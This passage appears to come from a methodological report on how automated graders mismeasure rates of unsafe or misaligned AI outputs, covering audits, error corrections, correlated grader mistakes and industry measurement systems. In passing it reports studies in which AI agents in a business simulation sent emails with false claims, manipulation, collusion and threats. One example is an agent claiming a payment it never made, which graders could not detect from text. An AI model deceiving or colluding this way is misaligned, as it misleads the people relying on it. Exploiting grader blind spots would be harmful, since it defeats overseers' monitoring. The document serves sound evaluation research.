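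Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three models with requests for harmful help in English and Hausa, a West African language, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the responses. Two experts labelled 270 of the 1,440 responses and found that the grader had missed 26 unsafe ones, which involved subtle harm, and flagged 10 safe ones.

The paper reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, but both figures are shares of all 270 responses. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 responses were unsafe and 75 were safe. The grader therefore missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. Misses outnumbered false flags only because most of the responses were unsafe. With these 13% error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction raises the overall unsafe rate from 64.8% to about 70%.

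The grader used by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* made very few false flags. They put examples of reckless advice on one topic into a model's prompt and measured how often the model then gave misaligned answers on unrelated topics. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers. For the first audit, Liu and colleagues drew 80 outputs at random from each of four conditions. Two people labelled them without knowing the condition or the grader's verdict, and a third settled the six disagreements.

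People judged 47 of the 320 outputs misaligned. The grader caught 40 of these and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 273, for a sensitivity of 0.851 and a specificity of 0.989. These are almost exactly the running example's error rates. The errors distorted the study's comparisons only slightly. With examples of risky financial advice in the prompt, the grader flagged 27.5% of outputs as misaligned and people flagged 31.3%. With examples about extreme sports, both figures were 26.3%.

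The same grader did much worse in a second audit. One reviewer labelled 80 outputs from later experiments, 14 of which the grader had flagged as misaligned. The reviewer confirmed all 14 and found 20 more misaligned outputs, so the grader had caught only 14 of 34 (41%).

Liu and colleagues deliberately included hard cases in this audit, so 41% is not an estimate of the grader's average sensitivity. But the hard cases account for at most ten of the 20 misses, because only ten outputs were chosen on the grounds that the grader had narrowly passed them or excluded them. The other misses came from outputs drawn at random within the experimental conditions. Among those random draws, the grader caught 7 misaligned outputs and missed at least 10, a sensitivity of at most 41%.

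All 20 misses came from conditions in which the prompt pushed the model towards misaligned answers. In one group of 16 such outputs, the reviewer found 14 misaligned (88%) and the grader flagged 4 (25%). Correcting the grader's 25% with the error rates from the first audit gives only about 28%. The scoring rule may explain some of the misses. The grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so a misaligned answer that scored 35 for alignment would be missed.

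*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. A grader looked for false claims, manipulation, collusion and threats in each email. A later stage checked factual claims against the simulation's records. The final labels marked 12.6% of the emails as misaligned.

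One of the researchers, who had also written the grading rules, labelled 50 emails to test the text-reading stage. The grader agreed with 92% of these labels but caught only four of the seven misaligned emails, a sensitivity of 0.571. It wrongly flagged one of the other 43, a specificity of 0.977. Correcting the 12.6% for these errors gives 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 55.7%. Seven misaligned emails are too few to estimate sensitivity well. The correction is also rough because the 12.6% includes emails that the records check added, and the text stage's error rates do not apply to those.

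The table compares the three audits that did not deliberately select hard cases. The last column shows the raw rate each grader would give if only 1% of outputs were unsafe and its error rates stayed the same.

| Audit | Unsafe according to people | Flagged by grader | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Raw rate at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said and Sani | 72% | 66% | 87% | 13% | 14% |
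| Liu and colleagues, first audit | 14.7% | 13.4% | 85% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Li and colleagues, text stage | 14% | 10% | 57% | 2.3% | 2.9% |

All three graders undercounted the behaviour in their own study but would overcount a rare behaviour. Said and Sani reasonably call their measured rates lower bounds, because most of the responses in their study were unsafe. A developer could not assume that rates measured in ordinary use are also lower bounds, because nearly all outputs there are safe. The false-positive rates might be lower in ordinary use, since those conversations contain fewer borderline answers, but the developer would have to audit them to find out by how much.

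### Uneven errors behind a good overall score

Researchers often summarise a grader's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + misses).

In his study of follow-up prompts, Crayton found that a scorer's errors can differ greatly between prompts even when its overall F1 is high. In his balanced sample of 288 responses, the automatic scorer made 120 correct flags, 18 false flags and 4 misses, for an F1 of 0.916. The table breaks down the errors by prompt, using Crayton's prompt names. The net error is false flags minus misses, divided by the 48 responses to each prompt. This is the signed bias that distorts comparisons. The last column shows how many false flags another grader, Claude Sonnet 5, made on the same responses.

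| Prompt | Scorer's false flags | Scorer's misses | Net error (points) | False flags by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 (33.3%) | 0 of 27 | +14.6 | 1 |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | 3 of 10 | −4.2 | 1 |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 (4.0%) | 0 of 23 | +2.1 | 0 |
| Existence | 3 of 32 (9.4%) | 1 of 16 | +4.2 | 3 |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 (17.9%) | 0 of 20 | +10.4 | 3 |
| Authority | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 0 of 28 | +2.1 | 2 |

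The counts are so small that chance could explain the differences between prompts. If the differences are real, they depend on the grader as well as the prompt, because Claude Sonnet 5 falsely flagged only one of the spontaneous answers. A developer who replaces a grader should therefore repeat the audit for each prompt, even if the new grader has a better overall score.

The matched cases described earlier give firmer evidence. In them, a difference of 9.3 points shrank to 2.3, and changing seven of the 600 reference labels would reduce even that to zero. Crayton's attempted correction for another pair of prompts was too imprecise to help, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7 points.

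His reference labels also came from AI models. If those models and the scorer all misread the same kind of answer, the study would not reveal it.

The style of an answer can also affect a grader's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change in output style alone could raise a safety grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant) tested 11 graders and found that apologetic wording could distort their verdicts on which of two sources was safer. A new model that apologises more than the old one may look safer even if it misbehaves just as often.

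### Errors shared with the graded model

A grader can also make the same mistakes as the model it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

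Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after they controlled for shared companies and, where they had the data, shared architectures. More accurate models may therefore be less independent as checks on each other. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, rather than from similar training.

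Whatever the cause, shared mistakes bias a grader. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The measured accuracy of a marked model then exceeds its true accuracy by

(share of questions where both are wrong and agree) − (share where only the grader is wrong).

Suppose the grader is right on 90% of questions and marks a weaker model that is right on 70%. Both are wrong on 8% of questions, and only the grader is wrong on 2%. If they agree on 60% of the questions where both are wrong, the weaker model's score is too high by 4.8 − 2 = 2.8 points. For a stronger model that is right on 95%, suppose both are wrong on 3% and only the grader is wrong on 7%. At the same rate of agreement, the stronger model's score is too low by 7 − 1.8 = 5.2 points. The measured gap between the two models is then 17 points instead of the true 25.

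Kim and colleagues found in the leaderboard data that graders inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, and understated the scores of more accurate ones. They recommend using true labels to calibrate the error rates for each pair of grader and graded model.

Safety graders usually judge an answer without first producing their own, so their bias could be larger or smaller. The risk is clearest for false statements, which a grader will probably pass if it would have given the same answer. An evaluation of lying would then undercount the falsehoods that the model and the grader share.

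Said and Sani found a possible case of a grader favouring its own model family. On a subset of 150 responses, their Gemini grader rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Both graders rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe. If the subset contained 50 responses from each model, the 8-point gap amounts to only four responses and could be due to chance. The gap also doesn't show whether the Gemini grader was too lenient or GPT-4o too strict, but human labels on the disputed responses would.

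### Why more graders do not replace human labels

Evaluators sometimes use several graders from different companies and take a majority vote. This works well if the graders make unrelated mistakes. If three graders each independently caught 57% of misaligned emails, 92% of those emails would be flagged by at least one grader.

Li and colleagues repeated their grading with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The three graders agreed on whether each of the 50 human-labelled emails was misaligned. All three caught the same four of the seven misaligned emails and missed the other three, so no voting rule could have improved the result.

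The graders differed more on the full set of emails, where their complete pipelines marked 12.6%, 11.5% and 10.4% as misaligned. Graders that miss the same misaligned emails would also produce similar rates, so this similarity does not confirm the figures. The voting rule affects the rate more than the choice of grader does. Counting only emails that all three pipelines marked gives 7.4%, a majority vote gives 10.5%, and counting any email that at least one marked gives 16.6%. Without human labels, there is no basis for preferring one of these figures.

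The Munich researchers found shared errors as well. They selected outputs that three of their four graders had misjudged and checked the fourth grader's verdicts. One grader was right on 54% of outputs overall but only 17% of those the other three got wrong. For two others, accuracy fell from 59% to 30% and from 51% to 23%. Some of this drop may come from a general tendency to flag too much rather than from confusion about particular outputs, but having the graders vote corrects neither problem. On several requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong.

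Under the earlier formula for repeated judgments, nine graders whose errors have an average correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to only about two independent graders. Adding more graders with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above about 2.3.

Even this overstates how much the panel can improve a rate estimate, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between graders. Suppose three graders flag the same 1,840 of the developer's 100,000 transcripts. The flags could all be correct with nothing missed, for a true rate of 1.84%, or all three graders could have made the running example's 990 false flags and 150 misses on the same transcripts, for a true rate of 1%. Both explanations fit every label, and both would still fit if seven more graders flagged the same transcripts.

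A statistical model that assumes independent errors would estimate 1.84% with high confidence, because independent graders would almost never make so many identical mistakes. People could tell the two explanations apart by reading 100 randomly chosen flags. About 100 would be unsafe under the first explanation and about 46 under the second.

A panel of graders can still make human labelling more efficient. Its combined score may correlate better with human labels than any single grader's score, which would reduce the number of labels that PPI++ needs. Disagreements between graders also help identify outputs that people should read. In the email study, at least one pipeline marked 428 emails as misaligned and all three marked 192 of them, so the pipelines disagreed on 236. Reading those 236 would resolve the disagreements but would not find misaligned emails that every pipeline passed.

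Human readers cannot detect some errors either. In at least one of the three replications, nine of the 50 validation emails were reclassified after a check against the simulation's records showed that they contained false claims. None of these claims could be identified as false from the text alone. For example, an agent might say that it had sent a payment when only the payment records could show that it had not. Reviewers who audit such behaviour need these records, or they will miss the same false claims as the graders.

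People also have to read a random sample of the outputs that every grader passed to find the misses that all the graders share. In the example with 990 shared false flags and 150 shared misses, only 0.15% of the transcripts that every grader passed are unsafe, so someone who read 2,000 of them would find about three unsafe ones.

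## Measurement systems in use

A company that measures a rate every day has to keep paying for human labels and may have to replace its grader at some point, problems that a one-off study avoids. Pinterest, Meta and Indeed have all explained how they handle label errors, Pinterest in the most detail.

### Pinterest's daily sample

For more than a year, Pinterest has estimated the share of each day's views that goes to content violating a given policy. Dobi and colleagues describe the procedure, which covers every post viewed at least once that day.

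1. Pinterest's existing safety models give each post a risk score. Posts without a score get a default, such as the day's median, so that new content can still enter the sample.
2. The system draws posts at random, with probability proportional to views × (risk score + ε). The small constant ε gives every post some chance of selection. Typical samples contain 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day, depending on the policy.
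3. A language model that accepts images labels each sampled post. Its prompt includes about 3,000 tokens of policy instructions, and it returns a label, a short reason and a confidence.
4. The system reweights the labels to undo the uneven sampling.
5. People label a random subsample, drawn with the same probabilities, to measure the AI labeller's errors.

The reweighting divides each post's views by its probability of selection. Because that probability is itself proportional to views, the views cancel and each sampled post counts in proportion to 1/score, ignoring ε. The estimated rate is

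Σ (label / score) / Σ (1 / score),

where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny sample contains two violating posts with a score of 0.5 and two acceptable posts with a score of 0.05. The violating posts count 2 each and the acceptable ones 20 each, so the estimated rate is 4/44, or 9%, although half the sample violates the policy.

Using the risk scores increased the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it made the 95% interval 46% narrower. But when Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power, to favour risky posts even more, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores. Violations then made up a fifth of the sample, but a few low-score posts had weights large enough to dominate the estimate.

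Labelling errors get the same weights as correct labels. In the sample above, wrongly flagging a post with a score of 0.05 would add ten times as much to the estimated rate as wrongly flagging one with a score of 0.5. The human checks therefore follow the same sampling design.

### Why Pinterest usually publishes the uncorrected rate

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate from the AI labels. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the measured gap between AI and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect.

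Dobi and colleagues want to keep the main metric simple, and when there are few false positives, the correction may add more random error than the bias it removes.

For a rare violation, the rule is to correct the rate once about one flag in ten is wrong, after weighting. In the running example, the false-positive rate is 54% of the raw rate, so the developer should clearly use the correction.

This rule limits overcounting but not undercounting. If the false-positive rate is a tenth of the measured rate, the true rate is about 0.9/s times the measured one, where s is the sensitivity. The two kinds of error cancel at 90% sensitivity, but at 50% the true rate is 1.8 times the measured one. The comparison with human labels can reveal such an undercount only if the human sample contains enough of the violations that the AI labeller missed.

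A constant error distorts a trend only slightly. If one flag in ten is false and the true rate doubles, the measured rate rises by 90%. Changes in the error are more serious, because Pinterest's weekly comparisons are designed to detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. At a measured rate of 1%, a rise of 0.06 percentage points in the false-positive rate would look like a 6% increase in violations. If that rise took the share of false flags from 5% to about 10%, people would need to check roughly 400 random flags from each period to have a good chance of noticing, by a standard sample-size calculation.

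False positives push estimates of low rates upwards, so Pinterest treats sudden increases as suspect. When an alert fires, the system labels the same posts again, and policy experts review the flagged posts that contributed most to the increase. If they confirm that labelling errors caused it, Pinterest re-estimates the labeller's error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days.

The job site Indeed applied the correction to its estimate from about 4,000 records, where the false-positive rate was 39% of the measured rate. The company wanted to know what share of its poor job recommendations it could fix using information its system could already represent. The higher the share, the stronger the case for making better use of that information rather than building new ways to represent job requirements. The corrected estimate was 66.6%, with an interval 37 points wide, which was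 narrow enough for this decision but far too wide to detect a 6% change.

### Cost, drift and confidential rates

Dobi and colleagues report that AI labelling cut the cost per thousand labels by about 95% and increased the number of labels about a hundredfold. Pinterest now measures these rates daily instead of monthly or quarterly. These savings are easy to verify from the company's own records without knowing the true rate.

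A daily system also reveals some kinds of drift. When Dobi and colleagues simulated risk scores that had become less informative, the estimates stayed almost unbiased but the intervals became 27% to 63% wider. Outdated risk scores therefore increase the number of labels needed for a given precision without biasing the estimated rate, because they affect only which posts enter the sample.

Changing the labeller can distort the trend in measured violations. On one expert-labelled test set, Claude Opus 4.6 had a sensitivity 18 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a false-positive rate 6 points lower. Switching from Gemini to Claude could make violations appear to fall when nothing on the platform had changed. Pinterest fixes the model version where it can, tests every update against expert labels, and periodically relabels old samples to keep the series comparable.

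A labeller that misses the same half of violations every day produces a steady series at half the true rate, so smooth daily figures don't show that the rate is correct. Expert judgement is the best available standard. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates and the labeller's error rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio in Pinterest's rule or tell whether a published trend needed correction.

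### Meta's models of fallible reviewers

Meta uses hierarchical Bayesian models to account for errors by human reviewers. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes Theodon, which the company deployed to estimate how common rule-breaking content is. Violations often make up less than 0.1% of the population, so Meta also samples more heavily from content that a classifier rates as risky. Each item typically gets no more than three human labels.

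Theodon lets both the true rate and the reviewers' error rates vary with the classifier's score, c. Reviewer a marks an item as violating with probability

s_a(c) × θ(c) + f_a(c) × (1 − θ(c)).

This is the equation for the raw rate, with each number replaced by a curve. The model gives each curve a Gaussian process prior, which favours similar values at nearby scores. Because the curves can vary with the score, the model can learn that a reviewer makes more mistakes on borderline content. The overall rate is the average of θ(c) over the scores in the whole population.

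Theodon's prior assumes that reviewers have a sensitivity and specificity of around 80%. At low scores, where nearly everything is harmless, a false-positive rate of 20% could explain every flag. The estimate there depends on having enough labels to outweigh the prior, which matters because most of the population may have low scores. On public datasets, Theodon predicted the true labels of individual items 1% to 4% better than earlier models, but this does not guarantee an accurate overall rate.

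Two of Theodon's developers helped build a later model, Maven, which adds expert labels. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) uses Maven to measure how well a classifier performs on yes-or-no tasks. Experts label a few items accurately, and crowd workers label many more with lower accuracy. Maven combines both sets of labels in one hierarchical model and fills in the missing expert labels with probable values. It can then use these values to calculate a range of performance measures.

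Maven uses only the order of the classifier's scores, not their size. It treats two classifiers alike if they rank the items in the same order, even if one gives most items scores near zero and the other spreads them evenly from zero to one. The time needed to fit the model stays constant as the dataset grows.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested Maven on simulated and real data, and Meta uses it to measure models in production. According to an earlier abstract on the AISTATS conference site, Maven's estimate for one of these models was indistinguishable from the expert-only estimate and had the same variance, with 42% lower labelling costs. If each expert label cost the same in both cases, the expert-only estimate used at least 1.7 times as many expert labels. This result covers only one model and does not show whether the experts were right.

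A developer could replace the crowd workers with an AI grader and keep the experts as the audit. The cheap labels would cost even less, but repeated calls to one grader tend to repeat its mistakes, whereas different crowd workers make partly different ones. The model would therefore need a term for errors that the grader's labels share, and expert labels to estimate it. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* models one such dependence, that between human experts, with a shared hidden variable. Its method also simulates how much another expert label would help, so as to use as few as possible. In Meta's setting, if the classifier under evaluation is also a language model, it may share mistakes with the grader too.

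### How much mislabelling would overturn a result

A study with two graders but no trusted labels can compare how much mislabelling would overturn its result with how much the graders disagree. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) does this in a study of how users react when a chatbot refuses a request. A model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so Kireyev used this variation, in logs of real conversations with 15 models, to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message.

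GPT-5.4-mini labelled most responses as refusals or answers, and WildGuard, an open safety classifier, labelled those that OpenAI's content filter had blocked. The share of users who continued fell significantly, by 3 to 17 percentage points, in seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with reasonably precise estimates.

Random labelling errors would only shrink such an effect towards zero. Errors related to the outcome could create a false one. For the open model Vicuna-13b, the published figures imply that about 22.5% of refused users sent another message, compared with an estimated 29.6% if the model had answered them. Suppose a share ε of the labelled refusals were really answers, and none of the users who received them continued. The continuation rate after real refusals would then be

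22.5% / (1 − ε),

which reaches 29.6% when ε is 24%. At that point the effect disappears.

The effect would also disappear if about 9% of the responses labelled as answers were really refusals and every user who received one of those refusals continued. The table compares both thresholds with the share of labels in each group that WildGuard disputed.

| | Vicuna-13b | Vicuna-33b | Koala-13b (not significant) |
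|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect (points) | −7.1 | −11.9 | −3.1 |
| False refusals needed | 24.0% | 40.2% | 28.9% |
| Disputed refusals | 9.3% | 18.4% | 4.3% |
| Missed refusals needed | 9.1% | 14.4% | 3.4% |
| Disputed answers | 7.6% | 1.5% | 16.2% |

For the seven significant results, the thresholds for false refusals ranged from 24% to 51%, or 2.1 to 7.6 times the observed disagreement. The thresholds for missed refusals were also above the observed disagreement in all seven cases, but for Vicuna-13b and the two GPT-4o datasets they were only 1.2 to 1.5 times the disagreement.

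These formulas can make a result look more robust than it is, because they hold the estimated continuation rate without a refusal fixed. Kireyev checked two cases by changing the labels and rerunning the full analysis. The threshold for false refusals fell from 28.9% to 24.5% in one and from 31.5% to 17.6% in the other. Both lower thresholds were still at least twice the observed disagreement. For Vicuna-13b, however, the threshold for missed refusals would be below the observed disagreement if it fell by a fifth.

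Kireyev also repeated the analysis using only WildGuard's labels. Six of the seven effects remained significant, although these intervals were calculated as if every conversation were independent, so they were probably too narrow. The effect for Vicuna-13b, which had the smallest margin, shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 points and was no longer significant.

Disagreement between two graders is an imperfect substitute for their error rates. If both mistake a partial refusal for an answer, their shared error counts as agreement. A human audit of responses the graders agreed on would show how often this happens.

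### Rates published about AI systems

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*, an article on Investing.com. Measuring rates this low by hand would require reading the conversations of tens of thousands of users, so the figures presumably rely on automated labelling.

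Rates per user, like the rates of occupied sites in the howler monkey survey, are especially vulnerable to false positives. Suppose a system wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000 and counts a user after a single flag. If the false flags are independent, the system will count about 0.05% of harmless users who send 50 messages a week. That is close to the entire estimate for psychosis or mania. A reader would need the system's error rates per user to correct the published figures.

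The human evaluations reported with these figures assess ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. For emotional attachment, experts found a 42% improvement over the previous model. Such ratings can show that the answers improved, but not how often the detection system counts the wrong users.

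Results from OpenAI's new tests can't be converted into a rate of bad answers in ordinary use. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes in more detail how it validated its graders. The study looks for signs that conversations with Claude might weaken users' control over their beliefs and decisions. One person rated 50 English-language conversations on seven scales, from none to severe, which gave 350 labels to compare with those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Because severe cases are rare, the researchers included extra conversations that a grader had predicted to be severe.

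This design tests whether the graders recognise severe cases, but 50 conversations are far too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if all 50 had been chosen at random, were harmless on one scale and were correctly passed by the grader, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate would be 5.8%. Because the sample includes extra severe cases, its accuracy also differs from the accuracy in ordinary traffic unless the researchers reweight it. Suppose the grader predicts no problem in 99% of conversations, and 15 of the 50 come from that group. After reweighting, one missed case among those 15 would add 6.6 percentage points to the estimated rate of problems.

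The researchers did less validation for conversations in which harm seemed to have occurred. They argue that a few confirmed cases give reasonable assurance of a low false-positive rate, because a grader prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. The false-positive rate is indeed low in absolute terms, since it can't be much higher than the raw rate. But when a behaviour is rare, most flags can be false even if the false-positive rate is tiny. If people checked ten randomly chosen flags and confirmed them all, up to 26% of flags could still be false, at 95% confidence, and the check would provide no information about missed cases.

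*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in AI models, publishes corrected rates. Seventeen models answered open questions based on psychological surveys. Three AI graders judged each answer, which counted as authoritarian only if all three judged it authoritarian. *AuAu* corrects the rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula, under the name "adjusted count", using error rates from human-labelled answers. The intervals are calculated by repeatedly resampling both the models' answers and the human-labelled data, so they include the uncertainty about the graders' error rates.

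The corrected rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 21.4%, with a 95% interval from 11.0% to 42.4%. For Grok 4.1 Fast it was 52.4%, with an interval from 34.4% to 100%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which needed no grader, most intervals were less than ten percentage points wide.
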